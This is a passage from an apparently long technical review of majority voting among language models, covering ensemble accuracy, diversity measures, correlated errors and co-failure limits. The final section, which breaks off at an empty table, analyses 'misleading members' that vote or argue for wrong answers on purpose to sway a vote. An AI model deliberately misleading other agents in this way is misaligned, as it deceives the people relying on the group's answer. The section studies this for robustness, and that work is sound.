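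Pooling two models' answers can also turn a hard question into an easy one. GPT-OSS-20B answered the last problem of AIME 2025 correctly only 16.5% of the time, and its most common answer was wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was less accurate on the test overall, but its most common answer to this problem was correct, appearing 30% of the time. Komiyama and colleagues found that drawing 70% of answers from GPT-OSS-20B and 30% from Phi-4-reasoning raised the limiting accuracy from 90.0% to 93.3%, a gain of one problem. This improvement depends on choosing suitable weights for the two models.

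When each model in the pool in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* cast one vote, the correct answer was the most common one on 60.9% of the questions. On another 33.3%, at least one model gave the correct answer but it did not have a clear lead, and majority voting was right on only 6.2% of those, through ties. Sampling each model repeatedly made the correct answer appear at least once on all but 0.3% of the questions, but an answer that appears in the pool can still lose the vote.

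## How often does a vote among real models beat its best member?

Whether a vote beats its best member depends on how unequal the members are and how often they share mistakes, so finding out how often it happens requires a count over real models. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) did this for every possible group of two, three or four models from a pool of 30. The vote was more accurate than the best member in about one in ten groups of three.

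### Every small group from a pool of 30 models

The pool of 30 models ranged from small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question, and their accuracies ranged from 49% to 85%. Kim kept the 356 questions for which a program could extract an answer from every model's response, then computed the votes from the stored answers. The models form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 27,405 groups of four, for a total of 31,900 groups.

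Oracle accuracy was higher than the best member's accuracy in all of these groups, but the three-member vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of them (about 405).

The vote beat the best member in 1.27% of all 31,900 groups, but this figure is misleading because of how Kim handled even-sized groups. A vote counted as right only if more than half of the members were right. Both members of a pair therefore had to be right, which can't happen more often than the better member is right alone, so no pair could beat its better member. (If ties went to the better member instead, the pair would return that member's answers.) In a group of four, at least three members had to be right, and none of these groups beat its best member. The 1.27% is therefore the 405 winning groups of three divided by all 31,900 groups.

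Four-member votes do better under other rules. When Kim left out the questions on which exactly two of the four members were right, 8.50% of the groups beat their best member. Under a plurality rule, 4.52% did.

The three-member figure of 9.98% underestimates how often the vote would win in a system that breaks three-way ties in the best member's favour, because Kim's rule marks every three-way tie wrong. The figure also applies to groups picked at random, since it gives equal weight to every combination, including ones that few people would choose, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus (85.4%) with GPT-4o mini (49.4%) and Llama 3.1 8B (51.0%). But a vote counted as a win even if it beat its best member by only one question.

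The questions Kim dropped were harder, with an average accuracy of 66% against 79% for the rest, but dropping them made little difference. When each group voted on all the questions its own members had answered readably, 8.05% of three-member groups beat their best member. Kim also repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. There, 1.09% of all groups beat their best member, close to the 1.27% on MMLU-Pro.

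### Why the more diverse groups did worse

A common recommendation is to build ensembles from diverse models, since models that fail on different questions can correct one another. Kim tested whether five measures of diversity predict how far a vote gains on its best member. The two simplest describe a pair of models:

- *Disagreement* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two gets right.
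- *Double fault* is the share of questions that both get wrong.

For a larger group, Kim averaged each measure over all the pairs in it.

Among the groups of three, those that disagreed more tended to gain less from voting, contrary to what one would expect (the rank correlation was −0.67). This is because weak models make many mistakes that strong ones do not, which both raises disagreement and damages the vote. A third measure, the share of questions on which at least one of the two models is wrong, was almost equivalent to low accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.99 with the members' average error rate.

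Disagreement, double fault and accuracy are tied together by an exact identity:

$$1-\text{average accuracy}=\text{double fault}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{disagreement}.$$

Both models get the question wrong in a double fault, but only one does in a disagreement. If two models with an average accuracy of 80% disagree on 20% of the questions, both are wrong on 10%; if they disagree on 30%, both are wrong on 5%. At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement always means fewer double faults, and either rate can be calculated from the other.

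Kim therefore compared groups after adjusting for the accuracy of their best member and of their average member. Double fault then had a correlation of −0.43 with the vote's gain, so votes tended to gain more when members failed together less often. The correlation for disagreement changed from negative to +0.29. The correlation for the third measure was unstable. It was +0.34 with a linear adjustment, +0.09 with a more flexible one and about zero in a smaller pool of 16 models.

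The result for double fault held in most of Kim's checks, though its size varied from −0.18 to −0.57, and it nearly disappeared among nine models from Chinese developers. Double fault is also a poor guide to which ensembles will beat their best member. Given one group of three that did and one that did not, the group with fewer double faults on a separate set of questions was the winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. High disagreement is a weak reason to choose a set of models unless they are about equally accurate.

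### Larger votes in medicine and law

According to Condorcet's theorem, voting should help more in groups larger than three or four. Two studies already mentioned polled a dozen or more models. The table gives their results in percent, with averages calculated from the individual models' published scores.

| Voters | Range of accuracies | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
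| Medicine, all twelve models | 65.2–88.3 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 88.0 |
| Medicine, six larger models | 83.7–88.3 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| Medicine, six smaller models | 65.2–86.8 | 77.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| Colombian law, fifteen models | 57.7–90.5 | 74.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 |

In the medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal took one smaller and one larger model from each of six developers. They also tried every possible committee of the twelve models. The best had four members and scored 89.4%, 1.1 points above the best single model. Because they used the correct answers to pick it, that score is an upper limit for any method that chooses one fixed committee from these models and takes a plain vote.

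They conclude that an ensemble does not beat the best single model, but the vote of the six larger models beat it by 0.7 points, and nobody chose those six after seeing the results. The gain is only about 21 questions out of 3,076 and may be chance, since the 95% interval for the vote of all twelve extended about 0.8 points either side of the measured difference. The vote also gained 0.7 points when they replaced the two larger models of undisclosed size with two open models, although the other four voters stayed the same. The vote of the smaller models, whose accuracies varied much more, scored 1.7 points below its best member.

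Differences this small also depend on whether the answer key is right. The comparison between leading models depends on the questions where they disagree, and the top four did not all agree on 445 questions. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 found the key wrong, outdated or open to dispute on 60 of them.

The vote did much worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which used 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The vote of fifteen models was right on about 257 of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 276. The oracle accuracy was 98.4%, or 300 questions. Gemini's lead over each of the other fourteen models was statistically significant, whereas the top four models on the medical questions were too close to separate. Outvoting the best model could therefore reduce accuracy more on the legal questions.

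The paper attributes the shortfall to models making the same mistakes, and a simple calculation supports this. If fifteen models with these accuracies made independent errors, a majority of them would be right on more than 98% of the questions, despite the weaker members. But the experiment does not establish the paper's stronger conclusion that reliability cannot come from consensus. The vote included two models that scored below 60%, and a vote among only the four leading models, which scored between 85.6% and 90.5%, might have done better.

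### Three-member votes with unequal and similar members

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, is mainly about the share of questions that every model gets wrong, but it also includes two experiments that show how much the choice of members matters. The first used 15 models from nine developers, ranging from expensive ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 to cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano. These make 455 possible groups of three. Chen compared each group's majority vote with its best member on two tests:

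- On 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member.
- On 480 questions from easier benchmarks, it was on average 2 points less accurate.

The average loss remained when Chen left out each model in turn, so it did not depend on any single one. Chen attributes it to weaker members outvoting stronger ones. The smaller loss on the easier questions fits this explanation, because models that all score highly cannot differ much in accuracy. Like Kim's count, though, these averages cover every combination of the models, and a sensible developer would not choose a combination at random.

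In the second experiment, Chen used only six models of broadly similar quality, with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. Combining three answers from different models was more accurate than combining three answers from the best model alone. The advantage averaged 2.7 points over 60 random splits of the stored samples and ranged from 1 to 5 points. Repeated answers from the best model were wrong on the same questions much more often than answers from different models, with error correlations of 0.80 and 0.42 respectively.

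A spread of 12.5 points is considerable, but all six models were good enough to be useful. Two weaker members need accuracies above about 72% to help a member with 86.5% accuracy, according to the break-even rule for independent votes on two options.

This is the best evidence here that different models can add something that more samples from one model cannot, but it comes from one group of models on one test. Combining the same answers another way gave a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. So did a repetition on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, where the gain was 2 points. Chen therefore describes the benefit as supported in one setting rather than established.

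### Quality against diversity

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, more often found that repeated answers from the best model were the better choice. In a *mixture of agents*, several models write answers, and another model reads them and writes the final one. The study compared a mixture of different models with Self-MoA, in which all the answers come from the single best model.

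The main comparison used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses to everyday instructions against responses from GPT-4. The score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for response length. The best of six open models scored 53.1% alone. When a final model combined answers from all six, the score rose to 59.1%, so the mixture beat its best member. But when the same final model combined six answers from the best model, the score reached 65.7%.

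To find out why, they tried about 70 mixtures on each of three tests with definite answers: MMLU (general knowledge), CRUX (working out what short programs do) and MATH (competition problems). They varied which models supplied the six answers and how random the sampling was. They then estimated how the final accuracy depended on a mixture's quality, meaning the average accuracy of the models that supplied the answers, and its diversity, meaning roughly how many distinct responses the six answers amounted to. The table shows the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

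| Test | Higher quality | Higher diversity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| CRUX | +4.5 | +1.4 |
| MATH | +4.7 | +2.8 |

Diversity helped at a given level of quality, but quality mattered more. Adding different models made the answers more varied but usually lowered their average accuracy, because the added models were worse than the best one.

Mixing models did narrowly win in one case, when Li and colleagues pooled the three tests into one so that no model was best at everything. Three answers from a mathematics model and three from a programming model averaged 60.0%, against 59.7% for six answers from the programming model, which had the best overall average. Using the right specialist for each test scored 62.7%, but this requires knowing which test a question comes from.

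Mixing models of similar accuracy did not always beat sampling one of them repeatedly, either. On MMLU, two models scored 66.2% and 66.4% alone. Combining answers from both reached 70.7%, while combining six answers from one model reached 71.3% and six from the other reached 69.0%. In a different setup, the final model read the answers in batches. There, adding the second model after 30 samples from the first raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

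These results are weaker evidence about voting than they may seem, because a model combined the answers. It could reject a popular answer after reading the reasoning, or make a good one worse. On MATH, the specialist mathematics model scored 69.6% alone but 68.4% when a general model combined six of its answers. The models are also small and old by today's standards. The trade-off should still apply to voting, since adding a weaker model also adds both different answers and more mistakes.

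### Asking a second model only when the first is inconsistent

Another way to limit the harm from a weaker model is not to ask it every question. Jianhao Chen, Xun and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, propose a method called ModelSwitch, which works as follows with two models:

1. The first model, preferably the stronger one, answers the question several times, using half of the allowed samples.
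2. If all of its answers agree, the system returns that answer and stops.
3. Otherwise, the second model uses the other half of the samples, and a weighted vote over both sets of answers decides. A model's answers count for more if they agree with one another and if the model has performed better in the past.

In all six models the researchers examined, when a model gave the same answer every time, that answer was usually right. The method relies on this pattern. Sometimes, though, a model was consistently wrong, and in those cases the system never queries the second model.

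Stopping early saves money but does not explain any gain in accuracy. In an unweighted vote where each model has half of the samples, if all of the first model's samples agree, the second model can at most tie. As long as ties go to the first model, skipping the second leaves the result unchanged. Any improvement must come from the questions on which the first model's samples disagreed and both models voted.

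This improvement was substantial with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, ModelSwitch scored 79.7% with up to 16 samples, while the better model alone scored 75.3% with 16. ModelSwitch beat self-consistency with either model on all the datasets in this comparison and used 34% fewer samples on average. On MATH, it scored 81% with 35 samples, while Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 79.8% even with 512.

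The paper also reports a gain of 10.2 points on MMLU-Pro, from 53.0% to 63.2%, but this overstates the benefit of voting among different models. ModelSwitch could use up to 15 samples from three models there, while the baseline was a single sample from the best of them. Sampling the best model 15 times would probably have produced some of the gain.

When Jianhao Chen and colleagues added models from strongest to weakest while keeping the total number of samples at 16, nearly all the benefit came from the second model. Going from two models to six raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.0% on MathBench and lowered it from 78.6% to 76.4% on DATE, a test of reasoning about dates. All these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the gains may differ in size for newer models that make fewer mistakes.

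### Which baseline is fair?

Comparing a vote with its best member is harsh if nobody could have known beforehand which member that was, because the top score on a test partly reflects luck. Suppose three models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On a test of 356 questions, the highest of their three scores would average about 82%, so a vote would have to exceed the models' true accuracy by about 2 points just to match it.

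Kim removed this advantage by randomly splitting the questions into two halves, choosing the best member on one half and comparing it with the vote on the other. Over 20 such splits, three-member votes won in 18.71% of groups on average, nearly twice the original rate. Some of the increase may come from the smaller test, since scores on 178 questions vary more by chance, and some votes that are really worse will therefore score higher. Even so, choosing one member using 178 labelled questions was at least as good as voting in more than four out of five groups.

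A developer with no labelled questions might compare the vote with the average member, whose accuracy is what you would expect from picking a model at random. Voting looks much better in this comparison. It beat the average member by 6 points on the medical questions and by nearly 10 on Colombian law, and it was more accurate than eleven of the twelve medical models and eleven of the fifteen legal ones. Voting is therefore a reasonable protection against picking a weak model.

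However, few people would choose a model at random. Someone who didn't know how well the models performed on Colombian law might still have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4 on general reputation, and each of these scored higher than the vote. When the leading models' scores are too close to show which is best, picking the wrong one makes little difference. The top four medical models scored between 86.8% and 88.3%, so picking the worst of them instead of the best would have lost only 1.5 points.

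A fair baseline should also account for the number of calls and their price. Kim's audit and the medical and legal studies compared a vote of several models with one answer from the best model, although the same number of calls would have let the best model answer several times and take a majority vote of its own answers. Josef Chen's second experiment and the main ModelSwitch comparisons did account for this, so their evidence for mixing models is more convincing, though there is less of it. The same number of calls can still cost very different amounts because prices vary between models. In the medical study, asking all twelve models cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one, and accuracy was 0.3 points lower. The best four-model committee cost 3.1 times as much as the best model and was 1.1 points more accurate.

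## Why do different models make the same mistakes, and how far does that limit a vote?

The fifteen models that voted on Colombian law tended to be wrong on the same questions, so the vote was much less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent. Large comparisons show that even models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer.

### How often two models share a wrong answer

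In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used stored answers from two public leaderboards to count how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

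The chance levels differ because HELM's questions have four options, while most of Hugging Face's have ten. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

On Hugging Face, two models agreed more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points), shared a base architecture (by 7.6 points) or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for these features. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, whereas sharing a company added only 2 points. Choosing the strongest model from each of several companies therefore does not guarantee that the models will make different mistakes.

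Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Their measure, called CAPA, uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their final choices. It compares two quantities:

- $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions.
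- $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

The similarity is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. By chance they would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they actually agree with probability 0.64, their similarity is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

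Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not extend to today's leading models.

Models also make similar errors on tasks other than multiple choice. Elliot Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event nobody could have foreseen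 makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Possible causes

Models may share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, developers train them in similar ways, or some questions mislead almost any model. These causes are hard to separate because existing models differ in many respects at once, and none of these studies trained language models that differed in only one.

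Some of the best evidence on training methods comes from a small comparison by Goel and colleagues. Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text, then tune it to follow instructions. The base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, had a similarity of 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Replacing Llama with Mistral 7B gave a comparable increase, from 0.02 to 0.16. Across the 130 models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. One explanation is that developers tune their models on similar examples.

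Architecture seems to matter less. Falcon3 also comes in a version built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. The two base versions of Falcon3 were more similar to each other than either was to Llama or Mistral. This again suggests that the similarity comes from training, though it is only one family of models.

Shared mistakes may also come from the questions themselves. If a wrong option looks plausible, models could choose it without having anything unusual in common. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. For at least one of these three, it still strongly preferred that answer when Bradley removed the question and left only the options.

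Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the models' agreement could be due to the questions themselves. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the estimates also reflected how tempting each wrong option was. After this adjustment, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

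However, the method estimates which options are tempting from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the measured similarity among those models disappeared, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to the questions. The similarity returned as they added models from other developers. The leaderboard models may therefore be independent once the difficulty of the questions is accounted for, or they may be so alike that their common habits look like properties of the questions.

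There is some evidence that the models matter too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They also had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. This detects shared patterns of writing, and they adjusted the measure so that it would not simply reflect character frequency. The pairs of models with the least in common showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong benchmark answers as the pairs with the most in common (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum).

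Their estimate of chance agreement allowed for tempting wrong options but not for models failing together on hard questions, so some of the excess agreement may still be due to difficulty. But every pair answered the same questions, so difficulty alone cannot easily explain why some pairs agreed more than others. The relationship also held after adjusting for the models' accuracy. It was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, but had the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

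Models might also share a preference for certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as would happen if the questions required the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from letter preferences. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. But this pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it does not explain why leading models agree.

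Models sometimes agree because the test is wrong. Bradley found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models on a public leaderboard had missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, but in six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. On the other 153 questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer varied widely and was usually higher than chance.

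A shared mistake harms a vote's accuracy just as much whether it comes from the models' training or from a tempting wrong option, but the cause matters when choosing the models. Using models with different training may avoid a mistake that comes from training, but it won't help with a question that misleads every model. If the answer key is wrong, a correct vote can be marked as a shared mistake.

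### When related models vote as a bloc

If an ensemble includes several related models, the same mistake can get several votes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied this with 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, but five belonged to one, Qwen2.5-VL, and three of those five were variants of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

On VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, the correlation between models' scores was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. A standard formula for $n$ equally correlated votes gives their value in independent votes as

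$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With $r=0.67$, the five Qwen models provide about as much information as 1.4 independent votes, but they still count as five in the vote. Bugaud applied a related calculation to the full set of correlations and estimated that all 17 models together were equivalent to about 2.9 independent votes.

Bugaud then divided the questions by whether the best model and the vote were right. The vote gave more weight to more accurate models.

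| Type of question | Share of questions | Best model's score | Vote's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models right | 41.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Best model and vote right | 47.7% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Best model right, vote wrong | 2.5% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Best model wrong, some other model right | 7.1% | 0% | 30.6% |
| No model right | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

The vote scores 0% in the third row because of how Bugaud selected the questions. (The best model scores less than 100% there because VQAv2 gives partial credit when human annotators disagree.) The meaningful figure is 2.5%, the share of questions on which the vote overruled a correct answer from the best model. Losing those answers lowered overall accuracy by about 2.0 points, but the vote gained about 2.2 points on questions that the best model missed. Overall, the vote scored 86.7% and the best model 86.3%. On another benchmark, GQA, the vote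 overruled a correct best model on 6.5% of the questions and scored slightly worse than that model overall.

The Qwen models voting together may explain part of this. When Bugaud gave each family only one vote, the score on the 2.5% of questions rose from 0% to 26%, which suggests that the size of the largest family matters. But any change to the voting rule would probably have recovered some of these questions, since they were chosen because the original rule failed on them. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 86.6%. Giving each family one vote also does not remove the correlation between families, which was not much lower than the correlation within them.

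### How correlation limits a large vote

Condorcet's theorem applies only if members err independently. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how accurate a very large vote on two options can be when the errors are correlated. In their model, whether member $j$ is wrong depends on a hidden score,

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j.$$

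All members share $U$, which we can think of as how easy the question is, while $\xi_j$ is specific to member $j$. Both are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and $\rho$ controls how much the shared part matters. Member $j$ is wrong if its score falls below $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw is below $x$. This threshold makes the member's overall error rate $\alpha$.

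Once $U$ is fixed, the members err independently, each with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\sqrt{\rho}\,U}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

A very large majority is wrong whenever this probability is above one half, which happens when $U$ is below $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\sqrt{\rho}$. As the ensemble grows, its error rate therefore approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

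As with repeated samples from one model, adding votes does not help on questions that most members get wrong.

The table shows the limit for members that are each wrong 20% of the time.

| Hidden correlation $\rho$ | Error rate of a very large vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote has an error rate of about 12% even with an unlimited number of members. Three independent members with the same accuracy would have a lower error rate, 10.4%. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the votes can beat this limit when all members are equally accurate and equally correlated.

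The $\rho$ in this formula is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the ordinary correlation between records of right and wrong answers. With an error rate of 20%, a correlation of 0.5 between hidden scores corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.29. Using the ordinary correlation in the formula would make the limit look too low.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated hidden correlations among 12 models on medical questions converted to yes-or-no form. The correlation averaged 0.55, with values of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. If each member had a 20% error rate, adding more members would bring the vote's error rate down to a limit of 16.6% at a correlation of 0.75, or 10.5% at 0.45. Using different families therefore helps, but even a vote among an unlimited number of them would make about half as many errors as a single member.

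The benefit of voting can almost disappear on easier tasks. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, they were between 91% and 96% accurate, but their average hidden correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, the formula predicts that voting reduces an error rate of 6% only to about 5%.

These figures are illustrative, because real members differ in accuracy and in how closely their errors match. With more than two options, a vote can also exceed the limit if the members that get a question wrong choose different wrong answers.

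### The ceiling set by questions that nobody gets right

When every member is wrong, any rule that returns one of their answers must be wrong too. The share of questions on which every member is wrong is called the *co-failure rate*, β, so the accuracy of such a rule cannot exceed $1-\beta$. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes and selectors such as the one built by Si and colleagues. It does not apply to a system in which a model writes a new answer after reading the others.

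The ceiling equals oracle accuracy, and it also limits how much a rule can improve on the best member. Josef Chen points out that the largest possible gain is the best member's error rate minus β, the share of questions every member gets wrong, because the rule can correct the best member's mistakes only when some other member is right.

Researchers often report the average correlation between pairs of models instead of β, but the correlation does not determine β. Imagine three members answering 100 two-option questions. Each is wrong on 20 questions, and each pair is wrong together on 10. This gives every pair an error correlation of 0.375, but the errors could be arranged in either of these ways:

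| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrong | 60 | 70 |
| Exactly one member wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Exactly two members wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Co-failure rate β | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 70% |

No statistic based only on pairs of models can distinguish arrangement A from arrangement B. A vote can also do poorly when β is low. In arrangement B, each model is 80% accurate and at least one is always right, yet the vote is less than 80% accurate.

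The difference between the correlation and β can become much larger as an ensemble grows. Chen shows this with a *common-shock model*, in which a share $\pi$ of questions defeats every member. On the remaining questions, members err independently at a rate $\alpha_0$. With $m$ members, the co-failure rate is

$$\beta(m)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m.$$

The second term quickly vanishes as members are added, but $\pi$ remains. In Turkmen and colleagues' model, by contrast, β falls towards zero whenever $\rho$ is below 1, because with enough members at least one gets even a very hard question right. The table compares the two models when every member is wrong 20% of the time and both members of any pair are wrong on 8.7% of questions. In the common-shock model, these rates require $\pi=0.069$ and $\alpha_0=0.141$.

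| Members | β with common shocks | β with hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| 67 | 6.9% | 0.05% |

Both models have the same pairwise correlation, but with 67 members the co-failure rate is more than 100 times higher with common shocks. A very large majority vote would still be more accurate with common shocks. It would be wrong only on the 6.9% of questions that every member gets wrong, whereas in the other model it would be wrong on 11.7%, including many that a minority answers correctly.

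### Measured co-failure rates

The only way to find β is to count the questions that every member gets wrong. Chen did this for several tests, using up to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 330 | 17 | 0.052 | 0.030–0.081 |
| MATH-Hard (mathematics) | 298 | 13 | 0.044 | 0.023–0.073 |
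| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.026–0.176 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0–0.03 |
| GPQA, options removed | 79 | 10 | 0.127 | 0.062–0.220 |

All 67 models took the two mathematics tests, 18 took the programming test, and 52 took the multiple-choice form of GPQA. The counts of shared failures are small, so the true rates could be much higher or lower.

On MATH-500, the hidden-score model with the measured average correlation predicted a β of 0.021. The observed β was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. Using a separate correlation for each pair of models raised the prediction only to 0.023. The gap between prediction and observation grew with the size of the pool. Pairs of models showed no gap, as expected, because the calculation uses their failure rates.

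Turkmen and colleagues found that the hidden-score model fitted their own data well, including how often many language models failed together. But they tested only 12 language models, on questions with only two possible answers. Both conditions make a common shock harder to detect, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

Some of the 17 MATH-500 failures may not have been real mistakes. The best model in Chen's pool scored only 83.6%, whereas Loo measured 98% on the same benchmark for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a single answer per problem. A pool containing a member that accurate would have a β of about 0.02 at most. Chen used a program to grade final answers and had already replaced an earlier version that misgraded some models. If the program or the answer key rejects a correct answer from every model, the result looks exactly like a common shock.

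The two GPQA results show how much β depends on the form of the question. Both forms used the same 79 questions, so subject matter cannot explain the difference. At least one model got each question right when it was multiple choice, but without the options there were ten that no model got right. On the models and questions common to both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% when the options were removed.

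One likely reason is guessing. If 52 models each guessed among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Free-response questions remove these lucky guesses, but they also remove the options, which can help a model work out the answer or understand the question. Five language models judged the free-response answers, so a few of the ten failures could be judging errors.

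### Two ways for a vote to lose

A vote can be wrong because no member has the right answer, or because a correct minority is outvoted. The table divides the results of the medical and legal votes described earlier into these cases.

| | Vote right | Some member right, vote wrong | No member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, twelve models | 88.0% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Colombian law, fifteen models | 84.3% | 14.1% | 1.6% |

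In both studies, most of the vote's errors occurred when at least one member had chosen the correct answer. The same was true of Bugaud's visual questions. Every model was wrong on 1.1% of them, while the vote was wrong on roughly another 7% where at least one model was right. On these tests, a better way to choose among the existing answers could in principle help much more than adding another model.

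On open-ended questions, shared failure may account for more of the loss. In Chen's results for MATH-500, the best model was wrong on 16.4% of the questions, and on about a third of those every other model was wrong too. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those questions right. That would have required a better model, or a system that could produce an answer none of the members had given.

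The middle column of the table also exaggerates how much a better rule could recover on multiple-choice tests, because it includes lucky guesses. If fifteen members all guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The fifteen models that answered the legal questions had a similar oracle accuracy, 98.4%. Individually, they were far better than random guessers, but a correct choice by one of them does not mean that it knew the answer, or that any rule could have known to trust it.

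## What can a deliberately misleading member do, and is it worse when members confer?

The members considered so far were all trying to answer correctly. A *misleading member* argues or votes for a wrong answer on purpose or under instruction. It can only cast one wrong vote if members answer separately, but if they read one another's answers before voting, it can also talk others out of a correct answer. An honest but mistaken member can do the same.

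### Misleading votes when members answer separately

Suppose $c$ honest members vote for the right answer and $w$ vote for the most popular wrong one. If $k$ misleading members all add their votes to that wrong answer, it wins when

$$w+k>c$$

and ties when the two sides are equal.

If a question has two options and each honest member is independently right with probability 0.8, a majority vote among three honest members is right with probability 0.896. If one of the three is misleading, the vote is right only if both honest members are right, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In a group of seven with one misleading member, at least four of the six honest members have to be right. The table gives the accuracy of the vote for groups of different sizes.

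| Members | None misleading | One misleading | Two misleading | Three misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
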